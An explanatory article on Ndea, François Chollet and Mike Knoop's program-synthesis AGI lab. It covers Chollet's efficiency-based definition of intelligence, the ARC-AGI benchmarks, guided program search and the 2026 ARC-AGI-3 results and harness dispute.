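# Ndea: François Chollet and Mike Knoop's program-synthesis AGI lab

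## The lab, its founders and the idea of intelligence behind it

Ndea is an artificial intelligence research lab that François Chollet and Mike Knoop announced in January 2025. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the founders define as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The lab plans to combine neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, with program synthesis, a less developed technique in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces a set of examples.

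Chollet created Keras, an open-source library for building neural networks that more than 2.5 million developers have adopted, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*. He had just left Google after ten years there, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. In 2019, while still at Google, he published a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles meant to test for it, now known as ARC-AGI. Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software automates routine work between other companies' applications. He gave up his post as Zapier's head of AI for Ndea, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. He also invests in AI start-ups, including Cognition and Braintrust. The two men had already worked together for some months before Ndea. In June 2024 they launched the ARC Prize, a competition with a $1 million prize pool for an open-source system that could solve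 Chollet's puzzles.

The name Ndea reads like "idea" with an n in front. The founders took it from two Greek words, *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning), which stand for the two techniques they want to merge. AGI is the first half of their plan. The second, according to the company description in Y Combinator's *Ndea*, is "a factory for rapid scientific advancement" that would invent things and bring them to market. In its launch statement, Ndea spoke of compressing the next hundred years of scientific progress into fifty, or perhaps ten. It ended the statement by saying that "our chance of success is low, but not zero". The founders argue that the attempt is still worth making because the world should have every distinct, direct attempt at AGI it can get, an argument that does not depend on Ndea being likely to succeed.

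Ndea is small. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, gives its founding year as 2024, lists a team of 15 and places it in the Winter 2026 batch, about a year after the lab's public launch. McKay reported in *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI* that the founders set out to build a distributed team of program synthesis researchers. Ndea has announced no product, but it produces *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast of interviews with academics in its area of computer science. One guest was Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, a founder of inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples.

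### Deep learning and program synthesis

A deep learning system is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers repeatedly feed it examples, measure its errors and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. The rule the network learns is not written down by anyone and is hard to work out from the weights.

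Program synthesis can start from the same examples, but it returns a program that a programmer could read. If the examples are that 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7, a search through short arithmetic formulas will soon reach "double it and add one", which fits all three and is as correct for a million as for 4. A neural network trained on those three pairs would in effect draw a curve through the points, and its training would not ensure that the curve stayed correct at a million. Ndea makes this distinction when it contrasts interpolation between data points with a search for programs that "perfectly explain observed data". Program synthesis in this sense is unrelated to coding assistants, which write software on request, because the program is what the machine has learned.

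The number of possible programs multiplies with every added instruction, so searching them one by one is practical only for the shortest programs. Ndea's approach is guided program synthesis, in which a neural network proposes which programs to try first.

Ndea's founders acknowledge in their launch statement that every frontier lab has started to explore program synthesis, but they think most labs treat it as a small component, whereas they consider it as important as deep learning. They also compare the state of program synthesis in 2025 to that of deep learning around 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and the technique took off. This comparison is optimistic. Program synthesis may be about to break through, but it may also still be immature because the search problem is as hard as it looks.

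### Intelligence as efficiency of learning

The taste for short programs found from a few examples fits a definition of intelligence that Chollet had published more than five years before the lab's launch. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, complained that AI researchers were measuring skill at particular tasks, and that a developer can simply buy skill. With enough hand-written knowledge, or enough training data, a system can reach almost any level at a fixed task without getting any better at learning the next one. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

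$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is a weighted average of these contributions over some range of tasks.

Chollet defined the terms exactly using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Each term refers to the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the system effectively has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information about the program that the system then receives. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program missing from the best solution to the training situations alone. It is zero if the test repeats the training, and close to one if the test requires something the training gave no information about.

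Chess is an example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than any nine-year-old. Its engineers had given it the rules, a method of scoring positions and a library of openings, so its priors covered nearly the whole solution. If Deep Blue and a nine-year-old were given a new game on the same board, in which the first player to walk a king into the opposite corner wins, the child would hear the rules once, lose a few rounds and play sensibly by the evening. Deep Blue could not play until programmers wrote new code for it, and on Chollet's account the credit for that would belong to the programmers. A more modern program that learns by playing against itself would need only the rules and would probably beat the child after thousands or millions of practice games. Such a program relies on experience instead of priors, and the formula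 discounts skill gained from either.

Many people would still prefer the program that performs best. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose rival definition Chollet discusses, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, regardless of how much training that took. By their definition, a system that performed at expert level in every profession would be highly intelligent even if it had needed more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. The developer would pay for that training once and could then copy the result to millions of users, which no human learner can do. Capability seems to be what matters to anyone who wants a diagnosis or worries about what a system could be used for.

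The founders reply that data can produce skill only where data exist. Nobody can supply a million worked examples of a discovery that nobody has made, so a machine for doing new science has to manage with few examples. This argument is strong for problems that resemble nothing in the training data, but weaker for discoveries that come from recombining known methods. How much of science falls into each group is an empirical question that cannot be settled by definition. The two views are also closer than they first appear. The formula lowers a system's score according to how much of the solution to the specific task it already has, regardless of how much training that took. A model that was enormously expensive to train could therefore still score highly if it picked up unfamiliar tasks quickly.

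Intelligence in Chollet's sense is hard to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his paper, grants that one can define generalization but doubts that anyone measures it, and expects little of mathematical interest from trying to maximise it. The doubt has some force, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, so no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The available measurements of efficiency also don't quite match Chollet's quantity. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his benchmark, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for his definition. But that figure comes from comparing cost with performance, while the definition concerns how much information a system needs in order to learn. The figure shows that accuracy alone misses differences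 between systems, but not that these are differences in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

### What an ARC-AGI puzzle looks like

Chollet uses the puzzles as a practical substitute for the formula. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is meant to test fluid intelligence, psychologists' term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than apply learned skills. Each task in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a test grid, choosing the output's height and width and filling in every cell. Grids range from one cell to thirty by thirty, in up to ten colours, and an answer with a single wrong cell fails.

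Here is an invented example, with digits for colours and 0 for black:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

2 0 0     0 0 0    0 4 0     0 0 0    6 0 2     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0    1 0 0  →  0 4 0    0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 3     2 0 3    0 5 0     1 5 0    7 0 0     ? ? ?
```

After the first example, a solver might guess that coloured cells move to the bottom row. The second example rules that out, because the 4 lands on top of the 5. The cells fall as if they had weight, so the test output has 6 above 7 in the left column and 2 at the bottom right. The rule can be written as a very short program that keeps the coloured cells in each column in order and fills the space above them with black.

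The format is meant to hold steady the denominator of Chollet's formula, which consists of priors and experience. Giving only a handful of examples limits experience. To limit priors, the puzzles are supposed to require only what small children already grasp, such as the persistence of objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that agents pursue goals; they use no language and no facts about the world. Keeping the test puzzles hidden maintains the generalization difficulty. These controls work only if a system has not practised on large numbers of similar puzzles. If a developer generates thousands of lookalikes for training, the system is again gaining skill through extensive practice, which a percentage score does not show.

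*PotARCin* (2026) notes that AI reasoning models had nearly saturated the first version by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the launch statement's claim that deep learning "crumbles when faced with open-ended problems", unless the puzzles capture less than Chollet intended. *PotARCin* explores that possibility by examining whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

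### The ARC Prize Foundation and its overlap with the lab

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit separate from Ndea, builds the benchmark's puzzles, runs the competitions and verifies scores. Ndea does not own the benchmark, but largely the same people lead both organizations. ARC Prize (2025) announced the change from competition to foundation on 8 January 2025, a week before the press reported Ndea's launch, and said that Chollet and Knoop had been its only funders until then. ARC Prize lists Chollet, Knoop and Greg Kamradt as its three board members. Kamradt is the foundation's president, and Knoop had brought him in to help run the 2024 competition.

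Ndea is also a donor to ARC Prize. According to AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*, reported contributions as of August 2026 included $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A donor list in ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* shows $100,000 from Google.

The overlap matters because ARC-AGI results are the most obvious evidence for or against what Ndea believes. If neural networks fail at puzzles that people find easy, the case for a new approach looks stronger, and so does the case for joining or funding the lab. The foundation itself says in its mission statement that true AGI needs more than scaling up existing models. In October 2024 it published *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), whose title closely matches Ndea's research plan. Ndea opened its X account the same month.

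None of this means that the founders designed the test to sell the lab. The puzzles predate Ndea's launch by more than five years, and according to ARC Prize, four frontier labs now report ARC-AGI scores on their model cards, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the test was rigged. But the benchmark and the method have been linked since the 2019 paper, in which Chollet suggested program synthesis as a way to solve ARC. Puzzles with short, exact rules suit a technique that looks for short, exact programs. Success on ARC would be weaker evidence of Ndea's prospects in a field like biology, where the data are noisy and the rules may not be short.

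To protect its scoring, the foundation tests models on hidden puzzles under a published policy and states that donations do not affect results. ARC Prize has also recruited an outside panel to audit the process, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and the New York University psychologist Todd Gureckis. These measures make it hard to believe that anyone is manipulating the scores, but they apply only to how the foundation runs the test, and the panel's listed duties do not include choosing the puzzles. The foundation deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so existing models' low scores on a new version are partly a result of how its designers picked the puzzles. How fast the scores rise afterwards, and which methods raise them, is better evidence about Ndea's thesis.

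## How Ndea plans to search for programs

Ndea's technical plan is based on an argument Chollet was already making before the lab launched. He argued that short programs handle new cases better than the curves that deep learning fits, and that a neural network can guide the search for these programs, making it fast enough to be practical. Using a neural network as the guide looks like the weakest step, because the plan depends on it for help with unfamiliar problems, which neural networks supposedly handle badly.

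### Two kinds of abstraction

Sorting is one of Chollet's favourite examples. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he says that a neural network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but only from a huge amount of data and with occasional mistakes. It then has to be retrained to sort lists of ten, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length.

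Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. Value-centric abstraction, or Type 1, compares things by how similar they are. Someone who has seen many beetles forms an idea of a few typical ones and matches each new beetle to the nearest. Program-centric abstraction, or Type 2, looks for exactly the same structure in different things, as a programmer does when merging two pieces of code that do the same job. Type 1 is fast and approximate and needs a lot of experience, while Type 2 is slow and exact and can work from as few as two instances. Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at Type 1 but almost incapable of Type 2. People combine the two all the time. A chess player, for example, uses intuition to pick out a couple of promising moves and then calculates only those.

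In their 2024 talk, Knoop and Chollet said there are "exactly two ways" to draw analogies, but according to the textbook, the two kinds are more of a spectrum, and a network can do some reasoning with continuous mathematics. If so, deep learning's trouble with exact rules is a matter of efficiency, which can improve.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. The talk's examples of failure, such as simple ciphers with an unusual key, come from language models of 2024 and earlier. In the textbook, Chollet himself credits OpenAI's o3, previewed in December 2024, with signs of genuine fluid intelligence. That model reasons at length before it answers, which is a form of test-time adaptation (changing behaviour while working on a problem). The remaining claim, that a fixed network handles novelty badly when it has to answer in a single pass, is a much weaker reason to start a new lab than it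 was in 2024.

### Why the program has to be short

A program that simply lists the examples with their answers fits them perfectly but is useless for anything else. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Bonnet and Macfarlane, 2024) points out that any set of examples can be fitted by some program if there is no limit on the program's complexity. A short program that fits is more trustworthy because there are so few short programs that a wrong one is unlikely to fit by luck.

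But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Researchers usually search in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of problem. In the puzzle where coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid, a program needs only one step if the DSL has a "drop" instruction, but it needs loops and comparisons if the language can only read and write single cells. Whoever included "drop" supplied much of the answer, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

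Some problems may have no short program. Chollet's example is recognising handwritten digits without machine learning. He thinks a programmer might reach 90% accuracy with thousands of lines of code that count closed loops and locate centres of mass, whereas a neural network does better with far less effort. His plan has therefore always included both program search and neural networks.

### The size of the search

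Suppose that a DSL has 50 primitives, or basic instructions, and that the right program is a chain of six. The number of candidates is

$$50^6 = 15{,}625{,}000{,}000$$

A computer that tests a million programs per second would take a little over four hours to test all the six-step programs. Seven-step programs would take nine days, and ten-step programs about 3,100 years. Real instructions often need extra settings, such as which colour to change, so the actual search times would be longer.

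Now suppose that a neural network looks at the examples and keeps only the five most promising instructions at each step. That leaves

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

candidates, a millionth of the original number, which the same computer would test in a fraction of a second. The danger is that the network discards an instruction the program needs. If it does so 10% of the time at each step, and the mistakes are independent, the right program survives in only

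$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

of cases. To raise that to 90%, the network would have to keep the right instruction more than 98% of the time at each step. A practical system would therefore rank the instructions instead of discarding any, so that a bad guess delays the answer without ruling it out. Guidance also only slows the explosion. A program of 20 steps still leaves about 95 trillion candidates with five choices per step.

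Knoop and Chollet compare the network to a metro map, which lays out stations and connections so that a traveller can see roughly which way to go. They suggest that a network could place grids in a continuous space, so that a line from the input to the output passes near the intermediate grids and hints at the steps needed. Or it could map the programs themselves, so that the search starts near the right program. Both ideas assume that useful programs lie in some smooth arrangement. In his textbook, Chollet says only that the evidence so far suggests they may.

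The network will be least reliable on unfamiliar problems. If it drops the right instruction 10% of the time on familiar puzzles, it might do so 40% of the time on strange ones, and the right program would then survive in fewer than 5% of cases. Chollet's best answer is his kaleidoscope hypothesis, that new situations are mostly new combinations of a fairly small number of familiar parts. If he is right, the network only has to recognise the parts, and the search can combine them. A wrong suggestion also does little harm, because the computer can run each program and check whether it reproduces the examples. But if a problem needs a part that nobody has seen before, neither the network nor the DSL will supply it.

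A more practical objection is that large language models already write programs, and the software around them can run those programs and check the results. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC puzzle and tested them against the examples. This is guided program synthesis, with a general-purpose model as the guide. Knoop and Chollet replied that accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. But their calculation assumes a fixed model. A better model needs fewer attempts to write a correct program, and language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o.

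Ndea is also not alone in mixing these techniques. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys a research area that combines symbolic search with gradient-based training. Ndea can still argue that a system designed around program search would need far less data and computing power than a language model trained on much of the internet, but it has not yet demonstrated this.

### Building a library of parts

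Researchers can also make the search easier by making the right program shorter. The best-known precedent is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021 and which Ellis, now at Cornell University, discussed on Ndea's *Abstract Synthesis* podcast. DreamCoder builds its own library of reusable program parts in a repeating cycle:

1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, with a neural network guiding the search.
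2. In the abstraction phase, it compares the successful programs and looks for pieces they share. If turning a piece into a new instruction makes the whole collection shorter, the piece goes into the library.
3. In the dreaming phase, the network trains on earlier solutions and on invented tasks, which DreamCoder makes by running random programs built from the library. The network thereby learns when each new instruction is likely to be useful.

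The next wake phase starts with a richer language and a better guide. DreamCoder arrived at two standard programming tools this way: map, which applies an operation to every item in a list, and fold, which combines a list into a single result.

If three of the six steps in the earlier example often occur together, DreamCoder can store them as one instruction. The program then has four steps, chosen from 51 instructions, and the number of candidates falls from 15.6 billion to about 6.8 million. But a library can grow too big. With 500 instructions, even a four-step program has 62.5 billion candidates, more than the six-step program had without the library. So the system has to be selective about what it stores, and the guide has to improve as the library grows.

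Chollet's plan in 2025 was essentially a much larger version of this. He described it in a talk that June, which The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises. A "programmer-like meta-learner" would assemble a program for each new problem from a global library, and add to the library any useful new parts it discovered. According to his textbook, all copies of the system would share the library, so they would need to solve each problem only once. DreamCoder shows that the cycle can work in small domains, but not that a single library can serve both grid puzzles and chemistry without becoming too large to search.

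Céline Hocquette, a researcher at Ndea, has worked on another way to shorten programs. In 2024 work with Andrew Cropper, she breaks each example into many small facts. If a task shifts every number in a list one place to the right, the system receives facts such as "the input has a 7 in position 2" and "the output has a 7 in position 3". It can then learn one small rule that relates each position to the next, instead of looking for a function that converts the whole list. According to the podcast's summary, this helps the system handle larger problems and generalise better on lists, text and ARC-style puzzles. The results still depend partly on how a person chooses to represent the problem.

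### Programs inside a neural network

Clément Bonnet, another Ndea researcher, has worked with Matthew Macfarlane of the University of Amsterdam on searching for programs that are not written as code. They released the first version in November 2024, before Ndea's public launch, and submitted it to that year's ARC Prize.

Bonnet and Macfarlane's Latent Program Network uses an encoder to turn the examples into a point in a continuous space, and a decoder to produce an output from that point and a new input. The point therefore acts as the program. Given a new task, the system adjusts the point step by step, in whichever direction makes the decoder reproduce the examples more accurately, before applying it to the test input. During training, they made the decoder predict a different example from the one encoded, so that the point could not just store the answer.

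In a simple task of pasting a pattern into a grid, the system failed almost completely on patterns unlike those in its training. After 100 steps of adjustment, it got 88% right. On ARC puzzles unlike its training set, the search doubled the system's score from about 8% to 16%, but an ordinary network fine-tuned on each puzzle's examples did as well with enough computing power. Bonnet and Macfarlane attribute the modest result partly to the narrow range of programs in the training data.

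A single point represents a long program poorly, so *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a sequence of symbols from a vocabulary that the network learns on its own. A second network executes the symbols one at a time, so a longer sequence can carry out a longer computation. The paper lists Bonnet at Ndea and the other three authors at universities, and its acknowledgments credit early conversations with Chollet that helped inspire the design. It is therefore the clearest published view of research connected to the lab, though it does not describe Ndea's own system.

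Searching over symbols is normally difficult because there is nothing halfway between one symbol and another. The researchers therefore let each position hold a blend of symbols during the search. A small change to the blend makes a small change to the output, so the system can compute which changes are improvements. As the search continues, the system sharpens each blend until it is close to a single symbol.

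In one experiment, the researchers trained the network to shift the items in a 20-item list left by one to five places, then tested it on shifts of six to ten. It scored 99%, while no competing method got above 3%. The learned symbols were easy to interpret. Symbol 231 meant "shift by one" and symbol 476 meant "shift by two", and for a shift of eight the search found a solution that used symbol 231 four times and symbol 476 twice. In another test, the network had learned only single operations and had to combine them. It scored 91%, against 29% for the best alternative. Without the search, the network's first guesses were no better than the other methods.

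These results partly support Chollet. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed either the discrete symbols or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%, so the program-like structure was essential. But the whole system is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, so it is an odd argument for leaving deep learning behind. It also needed a lot of training data (100,000 batches of 512 tasks), and the language it learned is very limited, with no "if" and no general instruction such as "add k" that works for any k.

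### From guided search to symbolic descent

In the textbook chapter, written after March 2025, Chollet calls program synthesis a complement to deep learning, not a replacement. By March 2026 he was presenting Ndea's work as an alternative. The outline of his interview that month in Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) includes the topic "Replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs". In guided search, a neural network helps find a program for each problem. Under the newer plan, the model learned from data would itself be concise and symbolic, and a method called symbolic descent would find it in place of gradient descent.

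Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatically generated summary of the interview, describes Ndea's approach as rebuilding machine learning on a new foundation instead of adding a layer to language models. It also suggests Ndea still uses deep learning to guide the search. The summary misspells the lab's name as "NDIA", so its finer details may be unreliable.

Gradient descent works because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, and calculus gives the direction that reduces the error. Programs have no such gradient. If "double it and add one" becomes "square it and add one", the program still gives the right answer for 2 but the wrong answer for 1 and 3. Deleting a bracket may stop it from running. Symbolic descent would need another way to tell which edit brings a program closer to the right one.

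The quantity to reduce, at least, is fairly clear. Chollet's approach follows the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever must be added to recover the data $D$ exactly. Both are usually measured in bits.

A string of 1,000 alternating bits (010101...) takes 1,000 bits to write out. The Python program `print('01'*500)` produces it exactly and has 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits per character. It needs no corrections, so the total is 120 bits. The program `print('0'*1000)` is also 15 characters long, but it gets every second bit wrong, and a general-purpose list of the errors would take about another 1,000 bits. The two programs therefore differ only in the second term of the formula.

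The same term allows for noise. If ten of the bits had flipped at random, the first program would still be a good model. Recording each error's position takes about ten bits, so the total would be roughly 220, far below 1,000. The example also shows why compression is evidence of a real pattern. There are fewer than $2^{121}$ programs of 120 bits or less and $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so the chance that a random string has such a short program is less than one in $2^{879}$.

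Minimum description length is an old idea, and other researchers have applied it to Chollet's ARC puzzles. *MADIL* (2025), from a computer science institute in Rennes, uses it to guide program synthesis. Researchers can use the principle to judge which of two programs is better, but they need another method to find the programs, which symbolic descent is supposed to provide.

Ndea has not published the algorithm, so outsiders do not know what language the programs use, how the method chooses its next edit, or what it does when no single edit improves the program. Ndea also has not published results showing how the computation required grows with program length, which would help show whether the method avoids the combinatorial explosion or only delays it. When the founders launched the lab with a plan for guided search, they rated their chance of success as low, and finding a substitute for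 gradient descent is more ambitious.

The interview also covered whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. In the 2024 talk, Knoop had made a narrower claim, that he believed a model with 7 billion weights and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could beat ARC. That much code is perhaps 400 kilobytes, while the weights would take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so nearly all the information would be in the neural network. A small core is quite plausible if only the code is counted, since the code that defines a neural network is also short. It would be far more surprising if the knowledge the core uses were also small. Minimum description length gives no general reason to expect that, because even the shortest possible model of a world full of unrelated facts can be very long.

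## What the ARC-AGI results say about the plan

A lab built around program synthesis makes sense only if deep learning cannot do everything by growing larger. Ndea's founders think deep learning will not reach fluid intelligence without a new paradigm. They assume that neural networks handle unfamiliar problems badly, that such problems call for exact, program-like models, and that a system designed to find those models will do so better than a general-purpose one. By December 2026, results on the founders' own benchmarks had almost entirely undermined the belief that neural networks fail at unfamiliar puzzles. The results gave some support to the idea that exact models matter, but they did not show that producing them requires a new kind of system.

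### From program search to reasoning models

Program search was the first method to make progress on Chollet's grid puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Similar solvers dominated for another three years. Neural networks overtook them in 2024, when test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering, reached 53.5%.

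In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on this first version of the benchmark, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. The foundation believes this confirms its view. It argues that ordinary language models, which answer without reasoning first, still did poorly on the same puzzles in March 2026, so making them larger was not enough. But the improvement came from another kind of deep learning. If every big advance within deep learning counts as a new paradigm, the claim that AI needs a new paradigm is hard to prove wrong, and it gives no particular reason to choose program synthesis.

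ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for the original kind. A team from Nvidia called NVARC won that year's contest with 24.03%. It used a small model by current standards, with 4 billion weights, and combined test-time training with large numbers of artificial practice puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The score was far short of the 85% needed for the grand prize, but it reflects what a team could do on a tiny budget, not the most that neural networks can achieve. In the foundation's analysis of the contest, ARC Prize (2025), Knoop was enthusiastic about "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate answer, but he still thought AGI would need new ideas.

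The large commercial models did much better on these puzzles, but the foundation suspects they had been trained on puzzles of this kind. In one test, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the benchmark's own colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, though it does not show how much this training raised its score. Developers can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

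### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win, so they have to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

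The designers also tried to make each game new. In one check, which uses the same logic as minimum description length, they ask whether a single program could play two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games probably share too much structure.

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40, a system that finishes in 40 actions or fewer gets full credit, and one that takes 80 gets less. To score 100%, a system must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, which makes this standard harder to meet. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores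 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The number of actions is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the percentage of puzzles solved, since each action is a piece of experience with the new game. But the count doesn't include the experience a model gained in training or the computation it uses. A system can consider thousands of moves before making one without lowering its score.

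Commercial models began near zero. The best verified score was 0.51% at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The scores rose steeply from July:

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
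| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Astra also beat people on action efficiency, which the benchmark was designed to measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

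### The dispute over the harness

The two columns in the table differ because of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. OpenAI raised the issue in July, after looking into Sol's poor results. It found that the foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

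OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. These scores can't be compared with Sol's 7.8%, which comes from hidden games.

In his reply, Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

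The foundation now publishes scores from both its standard harness and the provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the developer's own methods for managing memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness.

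According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the arrival of AGI based on Astra's 99.9% score. Constantin points out that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

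Constantin's headline goes too far, though, because the model clearly matters too. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two memory features. The adapter also seems fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a move ago, while the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

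The choice of harness matters less for Ndea than the argument might suggest. A score of 62.7%, or Fable 5.2's 81.2%, already shows that large neural models can learn unfamiliar games. The scores don't show how the models learn them.

### Symbolic models written by a neural network

Astra's notes from the standard harness look surprisingly like what Ndea would want a machine to write. In one game, it planned changes to two coloured mechanisms as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are colours. It also recorded which cell to click for each operation, so it could treat the controls as a small set of commands. The foundation had seen other models do this, but considered Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. It describes them as an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language.

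Astra went further when researchers let it run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, it did program synthesis in Ndea's sense. It first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks outside the games.

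The notes alone are modest evidence for his view. In the standard harness, they probably affect the model's play, because they are what it keeps from one turn to the next. But Astra did better with the adapter, which also preserves internal reasoning that outsiders cannot read, and the notes don't show whether that reasoning is equally symbolic. The foundation did not report how Astra plays without such notation. Macfarlane and colleagues ran that kind of test on their own network's symbols.

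Stronger evidence comes from Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented in the summer of 2026 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write the rules of each game as an executable program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan the next moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the 57-point gain suggests that explicit programs helped a great deal.

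That supports the premise that exact models are valuable for unfamiliar problems. But it weakens the case for a separate lab, because Schema did not change Sol's weights. A general-purpose language model proposed the programs and ordinary software checked them, much as in Greenblatt's 2024 experiment with GPT-4o. By September, Astra was scoring 99.9% on hidden games through an adapter that did not require it to write programs. If fluid intelligence depends on symbolic models, large neural networks seem to be learning to build them without a new paradigm.

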